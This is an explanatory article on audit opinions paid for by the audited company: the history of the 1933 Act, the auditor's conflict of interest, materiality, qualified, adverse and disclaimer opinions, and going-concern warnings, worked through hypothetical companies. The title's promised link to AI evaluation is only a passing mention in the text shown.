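# Qualified, adverse and going-concern opinions from client-paid financial auditors, and what they suggest for AI evaluation

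## What an audit opinion is and why the audited company pays for it

An audit opinion is a short written statement by an outside accountant, the auditor, on whether a company's financial statements are fair. US companies that sell shares to the public must publish one with their accounts each year. The company hires the auditor and pays the fee. Accountants, regulators and investors have argued about this arrangement since the 1930s. The argument is now also relevant to artificial intelligence, because some AI companies have outside organisations test their models.

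Financial statements are the accounts a company publishes about itself. The balance sheet lists what the company owns and owes on a given day, and the income statement subtracts a year's costs from its revenue to show a profit or loss. Other statements show cash flows and changes in the shareholders' stake, and notes explain the methods behind the figures. The company's managers prepare all of it, and the readers are mostly outsiders. PCAOB's *AS 1000* (2024), the US standard on an auditor's general duties, lists them as current and prospective shareholders, bondholders, lenders and other creditors. Hardly any of them can inspect the company's books. The managers can, but their jobs and bonuses often depend on the figures. An audit gives outsiders some reason to believe figures they cannot check themselves.

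Generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP) are the rules US companies follow in preparing their accounts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is the federal agency that enforces the securities laws and receives public companies' accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, inspects the auditors of public companies and writes the standards they must follow. It updated its agenda for new standards in October 2026 (Hagy 2026, *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*). An audit committee is a group of a company's directors who oversee its accounts and its audit.

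### What the auditor does and promises

The auditor first works out where the accounts are most likely to be wrong, then gathers evidence on those points. For a manufacturer, this might mean counting the stock in a warehouse or asking customers in writing whether they owe what the company has recorded. The auditor also examines management's accounting methods and estimates, such as how many of those customers will pay. The auditor does not check every transaction. The standard report in PCAOB's *AS 3101* includes a statement that the auditor examined evidence "on a test basis", which means by sampling.

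An auditor who is satisfied with the accounts issues an unqualified opinion, usually called a clean one, which states that they "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's position, results and cash flows under the applicable accounting rules. The auditor addresses the report to the shareholders and the board of directors, and states that management is responsible for the accounts and the auditor only for the opinion. The standards also supply wording for unfavorable opinions ("negative opinions" for short), for instance that the accounts are wrong or that the auditor could not obtain the evidence to judge them.

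A clean opinion offers reasonable assurance, which the PCAOB defines as a high but not absolute level of assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. The PCAOB puts no percentage on "high". Sampling can miss misstatements, and an estimate that looked sensible during the audit may look foolish months later, so a clean opinion can be mistaken even when the auditor has followed the standards. Allowing for such mistakes is fair to auditors, but it makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether a mistaken opinion resulted from bad luck, carelessness or a favour to the client.

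### How private auditors got the job

Companies were paying auditors well before any federal law required it. Banks and trade creditors had long asked borrowers for audited accounts, and from April 1932 the New York Stock Exchange asked companies applying for a listing to agree to a yearly audit. When Congress considered securities legislation in 1933, after the crash of 1929, about 85% of the companies on the exchange already had independent auditors.

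The drafters of the new law at first gave audits little thought. Their early versions called for an audit only where a company's filing looked doubtful, and government employees would have done it, according to Fritz (2012), who curated an online gallery on the subject for the SEC Historical Society. Arthur Carter, managing partner of the accounting firm Haskins & Sells and president of the New York State Society of Certified Public Accountants, argued before the Senate Banking and Currency Committee for using private accountants instead.

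The best-known account of that hearing is *The Concept of Independence in Accounting* (Cook, 1950), a talk that Donald Cook, an SEC vice chairman, gave to a meeting of accountants 17 years later. Cook said Carter had some trouble persuading the senators that accountants could give an opinion "uninfluenced by the fee they received". Senator Alben Barkley was openly sceptical and suggested that accountants on the government's payroll might do the work better. Carter replied that the government could not afford enough qualified people. Carter also explained that public accountants audit the work of controllers, the companies' own chief accountants. When Barkley asked who audited the auditors, Carter answered, "Our conscience."

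The transcripts confirm the exchange but make the decision look much more casual than later retellings do. Wiesen (1978), in *The Securities Acts and Independent Auditors*, reviewed them for a commission on auditors' responsibilities and found that the senators knew little about auditing and wanted to move on. At one point the chairman told Carter that the committee would like to get through with this. The senators asked mostly about manpower and money. When they asked whether the government could hire five or six hundred of Carter's colleagues, Carter doubted that such people would leave private practice and added that Washington would need new buildings to house them. Carter said an audit cost about $25 a day per person on average, and perhaps $500 to $700 a year for the average company.

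In 1958 the SEC wrote that the committee had weighed the question "at length". Wiesen disagrees, finding that the hearings did not focus on independence at all, and the quoted testimony supports that view. Yet a corps of federal auditors would have spared companies from paying their auditors directly. Companies would still have funded the audits through the fees they paid to register their securities, but they would not have picked their own auditors, and no auditor would have lost income by displeasing a company. Congress seems never to have made a considered finding that auditors paid by their clients would be candid. It adopted a practice that large companies already followed and that cost the Treasury nothing.

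The *Securities Act of 1933* became law on May 27, 1933. Its *Schedule of information required in registration statement* requires a company offering securities to file a balance sheet and up to three years of profit and loss statements, all certified by "an independent public or certified accountant". The schedule does not explicitly say who pays the accountant, but it lists "certification" among the sale expenses that the company must itemise, which suggests that the drafters assumed the company would pay. A 1934 law created the SEC and allowed it to require the same certification for companies' annual reports.

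### The conflict of interest

Readers of an audit opinion need it most when the news is bad. If a company has overstated its profits, lenders want to know before they lend, and investors want to know before they buy shares. If the auditor reports the overstatement, the company could lose the loan, its share price could fall, and its managers might lose their jobs. Yet the company pays the auditor, and for most of the history of US audits, its managers chose the auditor and could choose another one the next year.

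Regulators have openly acknowledged this conflict. Cook told the accountants in 1950 that they were "hired and fired by management" but still had to keep their judgment free of any bias toward management. In 2011 James Doty, then chairman of the PCAOB, spoke of "the fundamental conflict of the audit client paying the auditor" when the board asked for comments on limiting how long one firm may audit one company (PCAOB, 2011).

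Cook worried less about outright corruption than about subtle influences. An accountant who knowingly signs false accounts is an easy case for a regulator, but the most dangerous influences are ones the accountant does not notice, so an honest and skilled person can lack independence without knowing it. Lack of independence is also hard to prove. Accounting often allows more than one treatment of the same transaction, and when an auditor accepts the one management prefers, an independent auditor might have done the same. By 1950 the SEC had disciplined accountants for lack of independence in only three cases, and in each it could show what the accountant knew or intended. In one, the accountant had certified accounts that carried a lease at $100,000, knowing that the company had paid $15,000 for it the year before.

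Regulators can rarely prove bias, so they forbid situations likely to produce it. US rules require auditors to be independent both in fact and in appearance. An auditor fails the test if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude that the auditor could not judge impartially. In Cook's day the SEC already treated any financial interest in a client, even a single share, as disqualifying. The audit fee might be worth far more to the accountant than a share, but it was allowed because, under the system Congress had chosen, there would be no audit without it.

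Legal liability and firm size can help auditors resist pressure from clients, but neither removes the conflict of interest. The 1933 act made auditors liable to investors for untrue statements in the accounts they certify, unless they had made a reasonable investigation. Several accountants of the period thought this strengthened their position with clients, since an auditor could now refuse a request by pointing to the law. Wiesen observes that a large firm can afford to lose a client, whereas a small firm, or a small local office of a large one, may depend on a handful of them. Still, an auditor faces a lawsuit only if a misstatement later surfaces and does damage, while an angry client can leave at the next opportunity. Whether the risk of a lawsuit or the risk of losing a client influences auditors more is an empirical question.

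### Materiality, and an example

The conflict of interest can influence an opinion most where the auditor must use judgment, and every opinion involves at least one large judgment. A clean opinion covers the accounts "in all material respects", so the auditor has to decide which errors are big enough to matter.

The main US guidance on that decision is the SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), which gives the views of the agency's staff and is not a formal rule of the Commission. It treats a matter as material if a reasonable person would be substantially likely to think it important. Many companies and auditors had been treating errors of less than 5% as immaterial unless the circumstances were egregious, such as self-dealing by senior managers. The staff accepted the 5% threshold as a first step in the analysis, but wrote that relying on any percentage alone "has no basis in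 the accounting literature or the law".

They had a particular abuse in mind. Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman at the time, had complained of companies that deliberately recorded errors just under a percentage ceiling and, when questioned, answered that the amounts were immaterial. FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure* quotes the complaint and treats the bulletin as the response to it. According to the bulletin, a numerically small misstatement may well be material if, among other things, it

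- turns a loss into a profit, or the reverse;
- masks a change in the trend of earnings;
- hides the company's failure to reach the earnings that analysts expected;
- affects whether the company complies with a regulation or with the terms of a loan;
- raises managers' pay, for example by triggering a bonus;
- helps to conceal an unlawful transaction.

Several small errors can also be material together. Large errors can be material even if they offset each other. If a company overstates revenue and expenses by the same large amount, its profit is correct but its accounts are still misleading. The SEC staff regarded deliberate misstatement as possible, though not conclusive, evidence that an error is material, since managers presumably would not change a figure they thought no investor cared about. The guidance remains in the SEC's *Codification of Staff Accounting Bulletins*. Thomson Reuters'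 *No need to change SEC guidance on materiality* (2024) reported that experts who discussed the guidance around its 25th anniversary saw no reason to change it.

A hypothetical company makes garden tools and earns about $100 million in a normal year. This year sales were poor, and under GAAP it has lost $1 million. In the last week of December, its managers book $3 million of profit on an order that the company will not deliver until January. Ignoring taxes, the income statement now shows a profit of $2 million.

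The $3 million error is three times the size of this year's true loss. The managers argue that this year is too unusual to be a useful yardstick, which is a common argument and sometimes a sound one. They propose using a normal year's figure of $100 million instead, which makes the error 3%. Under the old rule of thumb, that would be small enough to disregard. The staff's guidance requires a closer look because the error changes a loss into a profit, and readers will think differently about a company with an unbroken run of profitable years than about one reporting its first loss. If the company's bank can call in its loan after an unprofitable year, whether the company is in breach also depends on the $3 million.

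The auditor should ask the managers to move the order into January. If they agree, the company publishes its loss, the auditor issues a clean opinion, and outsiders never learn of the dispute. If they refuse, the auditor has to withhold the clean opinion and publicly explain why, about a client that is due to pay it again next year. It would be easier to accept the normal-year yardstick, which can reasonably be defended, and issue a report with the same clean wording as one on accounts with no errors.

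## How qualified opinions, adverse opinions and disclaimers are worded and chosen

An auditor who cannot give a clean opinion on a company's accounts has three alternatives. In a qualified opinion, the auditor states that the accounts are fair except for a particular matter. In an adverse opinion, the auditor states that the accounts as a whole are not fair. In a disclaimer, the auditor declines to give any opinion. Auditing standards determine which alternative fits the problem and prescribe much of the wording.

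Auditors of US public companies follow the PCAOB's *AS 3105*. Auditors in many other countries follow International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 705, which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board wrote. National regulators republish it, and South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, does so as *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*. The two standards usually lead to the same opinion, but ISA 705 sets out the choice more clearly.

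### Choosing the opinion

The auditor first asks whether the accounts are misstated or evidence is missing. Accounts are misstated if they differ from what the accounting rules require. The company may have chosen a method the rules do not allow, applied an allowed method badly, or left out information that belongs in the notes.

When evidence is missing, the auditor does not know whether the accounts are wrong. A fire may have destroyed the records, or the company may have appointed the auditor too late to watch the yearly stock count. Sometimes management forbids the auditor to write to customers. Auditors call such a gap a scope limitation only if they cannot get adequate evidence another way.

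Uncertainty about the future does not count as missing evidence. Nobody can have conclusive evidence of how a pending lawsuit will end, so under AS 3105 a clean opinion is ordinarily appropriate if the available evidence supports management's account of the case. A clean opinion is no longer appropriate if the auditor could not get evidence that exists or once existed, for instance because management threw the records away, or if management's estimate of the loss is unreasonable, which is a misstatement. In extremely rare cases, ISA 705 requires an auditor to disclaim an opinion despite having good evidence on each of several uncertainties, because the uncertainties could interact.

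Next the auditor asks whether the matter is material, since an immaterial one does not prevent a clean opinion. If evidence is missing, the auditor has to consider how large an undetected error could be.

For a material matter, the auditor also has to decide whether the effects are pervasive. ISA 705 defines effects as pervasive if, in the auditor's judgment, they

- extend beyond specific items in the accounts;
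- fall on specific items that make up a substantial proportion of the accounts; or
- concern notes that are fundamental to a reader's understanding of the accounts.

AS 3105 does not formally define "pervasive", but it lists similar considerations, such as how many items the error affects and how much those items matter to the company. In its sample adverse opinion, a company records its property at appraised value instead of cost and leaves out certain future taxes. These errors distort the figures for inventory, property, taxes, shareholders' equity and profit. Neither standard sets a percentage threshold for "pervasive".

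The table in IRBA's text combines the answers:

| Problem | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts are misstated | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor lacks evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

### The wording and the reasons for it

A qualified opinion must contain the word "except" or "exception", usually in the phrase "except for". Both standards ban "subject to", which the PCAOB does not consider "clear or forceful enough". A hurried reader could easily mistake "fair, subject to the matter in Note 5" for a clean opinion with a cross-reference. The PCAOB also bans calling accounts fair "when read in conjunction with Note 1". The notes are already part of the accounts, so readers are likely to misunderstand the phrase.

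When an auditor qualifies an opinion because evidence is missing, the exception must refer to the possible errors in the accounts. The auditor may not write "except for the above-mentioned limitation on the scope of our audit", because that would make the problem sound like an unfinished procedure, when the reader needs to know that a figure may be wrong.

In the United States, an auditor who issues a qualified or adverse opinion must give all the substantive reasons in a separate paragraph directly after the opinion. The auditor cannot rely on a note in the accounts to explain missing audit work, because the company writes the notes and the auditor is responsible for describing the audit.

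The auditor also has to state the main monetary effects of a misstatement, if practicable. Practicable means that the auditor can reasonably get the figures from the company's records without taking over management's job of preparing the accounts. If nobody can reasonably determine the effects, the auditor must say so in the report. Similarly, when a company's notes omit information that GAAP requires, the auditor should normally put it in the audit report, so the company gains little by withholding it.

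An auditor who has found pervasive errors must not issue a disclaimer in place of an adverse opinion. Without this rule, the client and the auditor would both be tempted to settle on a disclaimer, since the client would avoid a public statement that its accounts are wrong and the auditor would avoid vouching for them. A genuine disclaimer must be worded plainly. The auditor writes "we were engaged to audit" instead of "we have audited", and leaves out the usual description of audit work because it might overshadow the disclaimer.

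For the same reason, an auditor may not soften an adverse opinion or a disclaimer by adding that certain items, such as the cash balance, are correct. The PCAOB calls such additions piecemeal opinions. Auditors may still give different opinions on different statements or years. For example, a new auditor who did not observe an earlier stock count can disclaim an opinion on last year's profit and give a clean opinion on this year's accounts.

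Under ISA 705, auditors title the opinion section "Qualified Opinion", "Adverse Opinion" or "Disclaimer of Opinion", so a reader can identify the type at a glance. In the PCAOB's sample reports, only the disclaimer has its own title. Qualified and adverse opinions appear under "Opinion on the Financial Statements", the same heading as a clean opinion, so an American reader has to find the words "except for" or "do not present fairly" in a long sentence. According to IRBA's text, a consistent form helps readers notice unusual circumstances, which is a good argument for the international headings.

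### One company, several opinions

A hypothetical chain of furniture shops reports assets of $400 million, liabilities of $250 million and a yearly profit of $20 million. Its bank can demand repayment of a loan if liabilities rise above 70% of assets. The chain rents its shops on long leases, and GAAP requires it to record each lease as both an asset (the right to use the shop) and a liability (the rent it has promised to pay). Management has left some leases out. For simplicity, each omitted lease would add the same amount to assets and liabilities and would not change profit.

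| Leases left out | Correct assets | Correct liabilities | Liabilities as a share of assets | Opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $401 million | $251 million | 62.6% | Clean |
| $40 million | $440 million | $290 million | 65.9% | Qualified |
| $300 million | $700 million | $550 million | 78.6% | Adverse |

A $1 million omission is 0.25% of the reported assets and brings the company no closer to any limit that matters, so the auditor can treat it as immaterial.

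The company has understated its debts by $40 million, which any lender would want to know. But the error affects only a couple of lines on the balance sheet, and a reader who knows the amount can correct them. The auditor therefore writes that the accounts are fair "except for the effects of not capitalizing certain lease obligations", which means not recording them as assets and debts. In the next paragraph, the auditor states that property and long-term debt should each be $40 million higher.

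With $300 million left out, the true liabilities are more than twice the reported figure. They also exceed the bank's limit, so the company may have to show its loan as due immediately, and the notes about its debts are misleading. The auditor writes that the accounts "do not present fairly" the company's position and again gives the amounts.

The auditor has to decide where between $40 million and $300 million a qualified opinion stops being enough. A natural threshold is $100 million, because liabilities would then be $350 million and assets $500 million, a ratio of exactly 70%. But an auditor could reasonably consider $90 million pervasive, since it would raise the reported liabilities by more than a third, so a client that wants the milder opinion has room to argue for it.

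Now suppose that the company has recorded all its leases correctly, but the auditor cannot check its stock of furniture, which the accounts value at $120 million. Stock affects profit as well as the balance sheet. A retailer calculates the cost of the goods it sold by adding its purchases to its stock at the start of the year (opening stock) and subtracting its stock at the end (closing stock). Each dollar of nonexistent furniture in the closing stock lowers the reported cost and raises profit by a dollar. If the company has overstated its closing stock by $20 million, a sixth of the reported value, it made no profit.

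Suppose a snowstorm keeps the auditor away from one warehouse, which supposedly holds $4 million of furniture. If the auditor can count the furniture a week later and use records of the deliveries and sales in between to work out what was there on the original date, there is no scope limitation, and the report need not mention the storm. If the records are too poor for that, the auditor can't rule out that as much as a fifth of the year's profit is fictitious. The auditor would probably consider the possible error material but not pervasive and give a qualified opinion, with an exception for any adjustments the missing evidence might have shown were needed.

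If management refuses to let the auditor watch any of the counts, the whole $120 million and the profit are both in doubt, so the auditor disclaims an opinion. An auditor who also knows about missing leases must mention them in the disclaimer.

The two standards differ when management restricts access to something smaller, such as the $4 million warehouse. Under ISA 705, the auditor must ask management to lift the restriction, then take the matter to the board and look for other evidence. If these steps fail and the possible errors are not pervasive, the auditor gives a qualified opinion. Under the PCAOB's stricter rule, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion if the client's restrictions significantly limit the audit. This makes sense, because a company that knew of an error in one warehouse might otherwise accept a qualified opinion to keep the error hidden. But the auditor still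 has to judge whether losing access to one warehouse is a "significant" limit.

If management's restriction could conceal pervasive errors, ISA 705 also requires auditors to withdraw from the audit where practicable and legal, and to disclaim an opinion only if they cannot withdraw. Before leaving, an auditor must tell the board about any misstatements that would have led to a negative opinion, and may have a legal duty to inform regulators or shareholders. Without such a duty, the public may never see the auditor's conclusions.

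### Why the SEC rejects these opinions

The furniture chain could show any of these opinions to a private lender. If it were a US public company, it could not ordinarily use them in its annual report. The SEC requires a clear opinion that the accounts follow GAAP. The *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017), the SEC staff's guide to the filing rules, explains that neither an adverse opinion nor a disclaimer meets this requirement.

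The SEC staff generally reject qualified opinions too. If an auditor qualifies an opinion because evidence is missing, the staff conclude that the company has not had the audit that the law requires. If the accounts depart from GAAP, the staff presume them to be inaccurate or misleading, even if the notes or the audit report explain the departure. A qualified opinion on the accounts with the $40 million lease error would therefore be rejected, even though readers could correct the error themselves. The SEC's codified staff guidance traces the policy to Accounting Series Release No. 4 of 1938. In rare cases the staff will accept a qualified opinion, but the company must obtain a waiver before it files.

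An unacceptable audit report is a "substantial deficiency" in a company's filing, and the SEC treats the annual report as late. The company can then lose the use of Form S-3, a short form for selling new securities quickly, and Form S-8, which covers shares for employees. Its shareholders may also be unable to use Rule 144 to resell shares that the company never registered for public sale. For a company that needs to raise money, these consequences could be worse than the embarrassment of the opinion.

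The company learns about the problem before the public does. According to the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2017), the auditor must give the audit committee a draft of the report and discuss it with them. ISA 705 likewise requires the auditor to tell the board if it expects to give a negative opinion and how it will word it, partly so that the board can supply more information. A furniture chain with $40 million of missing leases has good reason to add them then and receive a clean opinion. If $300 million is missing, correct accounts will show that the company has exceeded its bank's limit, so management will probably resist the correction more strongly, or ask the bank for new terms before filing.

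Qualified opinions, adverse opinions and disclaimers hardly ever reach the public. Treasury & Risk's *PCAOB aims to encourage more analysis in audit letter* (2011) reported a study that found only 32 of them in about 86,000 audit reports.

On the favorable reading, the threat of rejection leads managers to correct their accounts before filing, so its effect is not visible. Investors then get accurate figures, which are more useful to them than inaccurate figures with a warning. The policy also strengthens the auditor's position, because a client gains nothing by bargaining an adverse opinion down to a qualified one when the SEC rejects both, and the auditor can blame the SEC for the refusal. One commenter told the PCAOB that management and auditors already settle what a company discloses through an iterative process, which is slight evidence that this kind of negotiation happens.

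On the unfavorable reading, the policy deprives the public of a useful set of grades. As with the garden-tool company, investors never learn that the auditor had to force a correction, even one of $300 million. The policy may also discourage auditors from objecting. An auditor with a moderate concern might be willing to publish a qualified opinion if it would only embarrass the client. But because it could also cut the client off from investors' money, the auditor has a strong incentive to decide that the error is immaterial.

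The rarity of these opinions fits both readings. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know which corrections auditors asked for, got and dropped, but auditors' working papers are not public. The threat probably works best on errors like the missing leases, where GAAP is clear and the amount is easy to calculate. It is probably weaker in disputes about estimates or materiality, because the auditor can give way and still defend the clean opinion.

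### The opinion on internal control

SEC filings do contain one type of adverse opinion, on a company's internal control over financial reporting. Larger US public companies need an auditor's opinion on these controls, which are the checks that are supposed to keep errors out of the accounts. At the furniture chain, one such check might require a second employee to compare the signed leases with the balance sheet every quarter.

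In an audit of a company's controls over financial reporting, the auditor looks for material weaknesses. A material weakness is a flaw in the controls, or a combination of flaws, that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement getting through. Under AS 2201, the PCAOB's standard for these audits, a single material weakness requires an adverse opinion. The auditor cannot write that the controls are effective "except for" the weakness.

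An adverse opinion on controls can accompany a clean opinion on the accounts, because the company may have corrected every material error before publication. The SEC staff's list of unacceptable opinions covers only opinions on the accounts. Under the manual, an auditor who gives an adverse opinion on controls should disclose whether it affected the opinion on the accounts.

This opinion can therefore reveal some of what the corrections conceal. Suppose the auditor discovers the furniture chain's $40 million of missing leases and management adds them. The published accounts are then correct and receive a clean opinion. But the company's own checks failed to catch a material error, which is strong evidence of a material weakness. The auditor may therefore have to publish an adverse opinion on controls, and investors would learn that something had gone wrong.

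The opinion is a limited substitute for the missing grades. It describes the controls at the end of the fiscal year, so a company that fixes a weakness in time can avoid an adverse opinion. Smaller public companies and "emerging growth companies", which are mostly recently listed, do not need an auditor's opinion on controls, though management generally still has to assess the controls itself.

### Critical audit matters

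Investors have long wanted auditors to tell them more than whether a company passed. The PCAOB acknowledged in its *Proposed Auditing Standard* (2016) that the audit report conveyed "very little" of what the auditor had learned and had generally stayed the same since the 1940s. It proposed adding commentary but kept the pass/fail opinion, which it called a useful signal.

The commentary covers critical audit matters. Under the final rules, which the board adopted in 2017, a matter qualifies if the auditor discussed it, or had to discuss it, with the audit committee, if it relates to material accounts or notes, and if it involved "especially challenging, subjective, or complex" judgment by the auditor. The report has to identify each matter, explain why it was difficult, describe how the auditor dealt with it and point to the relevant part of the accounts. The furniture chain's auditor might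 explain that the value of the leases depends on how long the company will keep each shop, and describe how the audit team tested management's assumptions.

Critical audit matters do not qualify the auditor's opinion, and the auditor must state that communicating them "does not alter in any way our opinion on the financial statements". The PCAOB expected most audits under the requirement to produce at least one, so their presence is not a sign of trouble. They accompany both clean and qualified opinions, but the PCAOB does not require them with an adverse opinion or a disclaimer because it considers the reason for such an opinion the most important thing for investors to know.

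Companies and many smaller accounting firms opposed the requirement. Some objected that the commentary would repeat what companies already disclosed, turn into boilerplate or encourage lawsuits. Several commenters predicted that the requirement would give auditors leverage, since managers would rather improve their own notes than let the auditor reveal something first. According to the SEC's notice, the PCAOB regarded better company disclosure as an indirect benefit.

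Several investors wanted auditors to go further and report what they had found, for example whether management's estimates were balanced, mildly optimistic or mildly pessimistic. This would have put a graded judgment inside a clean report, without the consequences of a qualified opinion. The PCAOB encouraged auditors to include findings but did not require them to, and it warned against any language that implied a separate opinion on the matter. An auditor who considers the furniture chain's estimates mildly optimistic may say so, but may also describe the testing without giving that conclusion.

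## How an auditor reports doubt that a company will survive

A company can prepare its accounts correctly and still be about to run out of money. If an auditor seriously doubts that a US public company will survive, it usually gives a clean opinion and adds a paragraph stating the doubt. Accountants call such a report a going-concern opinion. The SEC accepts these reports, so this kind of bad news from auditors does reach investors.

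### The going-concern assumption

A going concern is a business that will keep operating for the foreseeable future. Companies normally prepare their accounts assuming they are going concerns, and will use their assets and pay their debts in the ordinary course of business. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 570 (Revised 2024), Going Concern* (2025), a national edition of the international standard, rules out this assumption if management intends to liquidate the company or stop operating, or has no realistic alternative to doing so.

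A hypothetical maker of hearing aids has $24 million in cash on December 31, 2027. It records its equipment at $40 million, which is the purchase price less an allowance for wear. It owes $35 million, none of it due before 2032. Its accounts therefore show a shareholders' stake of $29 million. The $40 million figure makes sense if the company will use the equipment for years. If the company closes, the equipment will sell for perhaps $10 million at auction, and the lenders will want their money at once. The company would then have $34 million to pay $35 million of debts, and the shareholders would get nothing.

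The company spends $3 million a month more than it takes in, so its cash will last eight months, until the end of August 2028. Management is negotiating a $15 million bank loan, but nobody has signed the agreement. The company plans to publish its accounts on March 15, 2028.

### The auditor's steps under AS 2415

The PCAOB's *AS 2415* requires the auditor, in every audit of a US public company, to evaluate whether there is "substantial doubt" about the company's ability to continue as a going concern. Ordinary audit work, such as reading board minutes, checking compliance with loan terms and asking the company's lawyers about lawsuits, should reveal signs of distress, so the auditor does not have to design tests solely for this purpose. These signs include repeated losses, missed loan payments, suppliers who refuse the usual credit, strikes, and the loss of a main customer or a key patent.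 Some signs matter only in combination. The hearing-aid company's losses and eight months of cash clearly raise the question of whether it can continue.

Next, the auditor asks how management plans to deal with the problem and judges whether the plans are likely to work. Management might propose to sell assets, borrow, postpone spending or raise money from shareholders. The auditor needs evidence for the parts of the plans that matter most. If management wants to sell a building, for example, the auditor considers whether anyone is likely to buy it and whether the company's loan agreements permit the sale. If the plans depend on a forecast, the auditor compares management's earlier forecasts with what happened.

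The hearing-aid company plans to rely on the loan, which would fund it for another five months. A draft loan agreement is much weaker evidence than a signed one, because the bank can still decide not to lend. The auditor can ask the bank how far the talks have gone, but will probably conclude that substantial doubt remains unless the bank commits to the loan.

The auditor must then check that the notes to the accounts disclose the problem adequately, and must add a separately titled paragraph immediately after the opinion. In the PCAOB's model paragraph, the auditor explains that the accounts assume the company will continue, points to the note describing its difficulties, and states that these "raise substantial doubt about its ability to continue as a going concern". The auditor ends by warning that the accounts include no adjustments for the outcome. The hearing-aid company's balance sheet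 therefore still lists the equipment at $40 million.

If the bank signs the loan before the auditor finishes, the auditor may no longer have the doubt and so may leave out the going-concern paragraph. The auditor must still consider whether the notes should describe the difficulties that caused the doubt. If the bank signs in April, after the company has published its accounts, management may ask for a new report without the paragraph. Under the PCAOB's *AI 15*, an official interpretation of the standard, the auditor may refuse. An auditor who agrees must first audit the loan and reassess the company's prospects as of the new date.

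AS 2415 sets no probability threshold for "substantial doubt". It states that auditors are not responsible for predicting the future, that a report without a going-concern paragraph gives no assurance of survival, and that a company's failure within the year does not in itself show that the audit was inadequate. Without a defined threshold, it is hard to show that an auditor should have given a warning but didn't.

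### How far ahead the auditor and management look

In 2014, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes US accounting rules (GAAP), issued ASU 2014-15, which requires managers to assess whether their company will survive. Previously, only the auditor had to do this. The requirement applied to fiscal years ending after December 15, 2016. Managers must look ahead over a different period than auditors do under AS 2415, and the period in the international rules differs from both.

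| Rule | Who applies it | Period covered | End of the period for the hearing-aid company |
|---|---|---|---|
| AS 2415 | Auditors of US public companies | At most one year from the balance-sheet date | December 31, 2028 |
| ASU 2014-15 | Managers under US GAAP | One year from the date the company issues its accounts | March 15, 2029 |
| IAS 1 | Managers under international accounting rules | At least 12 months from the balance-sheet date | December 31, 2028, or later |
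| ISA 570 (Revised 2024) | Auditors under international standards | At least 12 months from approval of the accounts | March 15, 2029, or later, if the board approves the accounts on the day of publication |

The ten-week gap can matter. If the bank signs in time, the hearing-aid company will have $39 million, enough to last until the end of January 2029. That is past the auditor's deadline, but the company needs $43.5 million to reach management's. Management might therefore have to disclose substantial doubt in the notes while the auditor has no duty to add the paragraph.

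Bradbury, Fargher and colleagues suggest in *Going Concern Uncertainty* (2022) that AS 2415 has narrowed this gap, but its time limit is the same as in the standard it replaced. They also point out that the thresholds differ. Under ASU 2014-15, substantial doubt exists if it is "probable" that the company will be unable to pay its debts as they fall due. *PCAOB Leaves No Doubt About Going Concern* (Orenstein, 2014) reports that, less than a month after the FASB issued that definition, the PCAOB told auditors to keep using their own standard. Ryu and Clifton explain in *Changes in auditing/accounting standards and auditor's going concern reporting* that US auditors of private companies have used management's time limit since a 2017 standard.

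### When a warning is not enough

The opinion stays clean because the auditor has found nothing wrong with the accounts. The uncertainty is about the future, as it is with a pending lawsuit. Readers have the facts they need if the hearing-aid company's notes explain that its cash will run out in August and that the loan is unsigned.

If management writes only that it is "in talks about new credit facilities" and leaves out the August date, the disclosure is inadequate. That is a departure from GAAP, so the auditor must give a qualified or adverse opinion. Managers can argue to some extent about what is adequate. Bradbury and colleagues examined 127 Australian companies whose auditors had reported doubts about their survival in 2020, and found that management's disclosures varied widely.

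Using the wrong basis of accounting is more serious. If the bank refuses the loan and the board decides in February to close the company, the equipment can no longer stay at $40 million. Under ISA 570, an auditor must give an adverse opinion if management wrongly keeps the going-concern assumption, and a qualified opinion is not an option. Management should instead prepare accounts on a liquidation basis, which reflects what the company can get for its assets as it winds up. If the new basis is acceptable and the notes explain it, the auditor can give a clean opinion and add a paragraph drawing attention to the change, according to the IAASB's *Reporting Going Concern Matters in the Auditor's Report* (2025). (The IAASB is the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board.)

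The SEC's objections to the other negative opinions do not apply to a clean opinion with a going-concern paragraph, because the accounts follow GAAP and the auditor has completed the audit. AS 2415 also permits an auditor to disclaim an opinion because of doubts that the company will survive, but the SEC staff reject that disclaimer as they reject any other.

They also require the company to disclose its difficulties prominently and to describe a viable plan for surviving at least 12 months from the balance-sheet date. The hearing-aid company needs $36 million for those 12 months and has $24 million, so its plan must raise $12 million. The plan can rely on uncertain funding. It can even be a "best efforts" share sale, in which the broker promises only to try to find buyers, as long as the company discloses the minimum it needs to raise. A company with no viable plan may have to switch to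 liquidation accounts.

The PCAOB and the SEC staff forbid conditional wording. The hearing-aid company's auditor cannot write that there is substantial doubt "unless the company obtains the loan". Management would probably prefer that sentence, since it makes the problem sound like a formality. But the auditor has already considered the loan and concluded that doubt remains. Almost any company would fail if its losses continued and nobody lent it money, so a conditional warning would give readers very little information. The ban also prevents an auditor from offering this wording as a compromise to a client who fears that the warning will scare off the bank.

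### From "subject to" to a separate paragraph

Until the late 1980s, an American auditor who doubted that a company would survive could give a qualified opinion, saying the accounts were fair "subject to" the outcome of the uncertainty. According to *Uncertainty and the subject-to qualification*, a 1985 article, the phrase was originally meant to cover both uncertainty and unfair accounts, but had come to mean only uncertainty about future events. Supporters and opponents of the phrase disagreed about whether auditors should be expected to predict how uncertainties would turn out. A 1982 draft standard had proposed dropping the phrase.

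The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which then wrote the standards for all US audits, abolished the "subject to" qualification in April 1988. Its *Reports on audited financial statements* (1988) moved the discussion of the uncertainty to an explanatory paragraph after the opinion. This was one of nine standards on the "expectation gap", which the AICPA's *Expectation gap standards* (1992) defines as the difference between what the public believes auditors are responsible for and what auditors believe.

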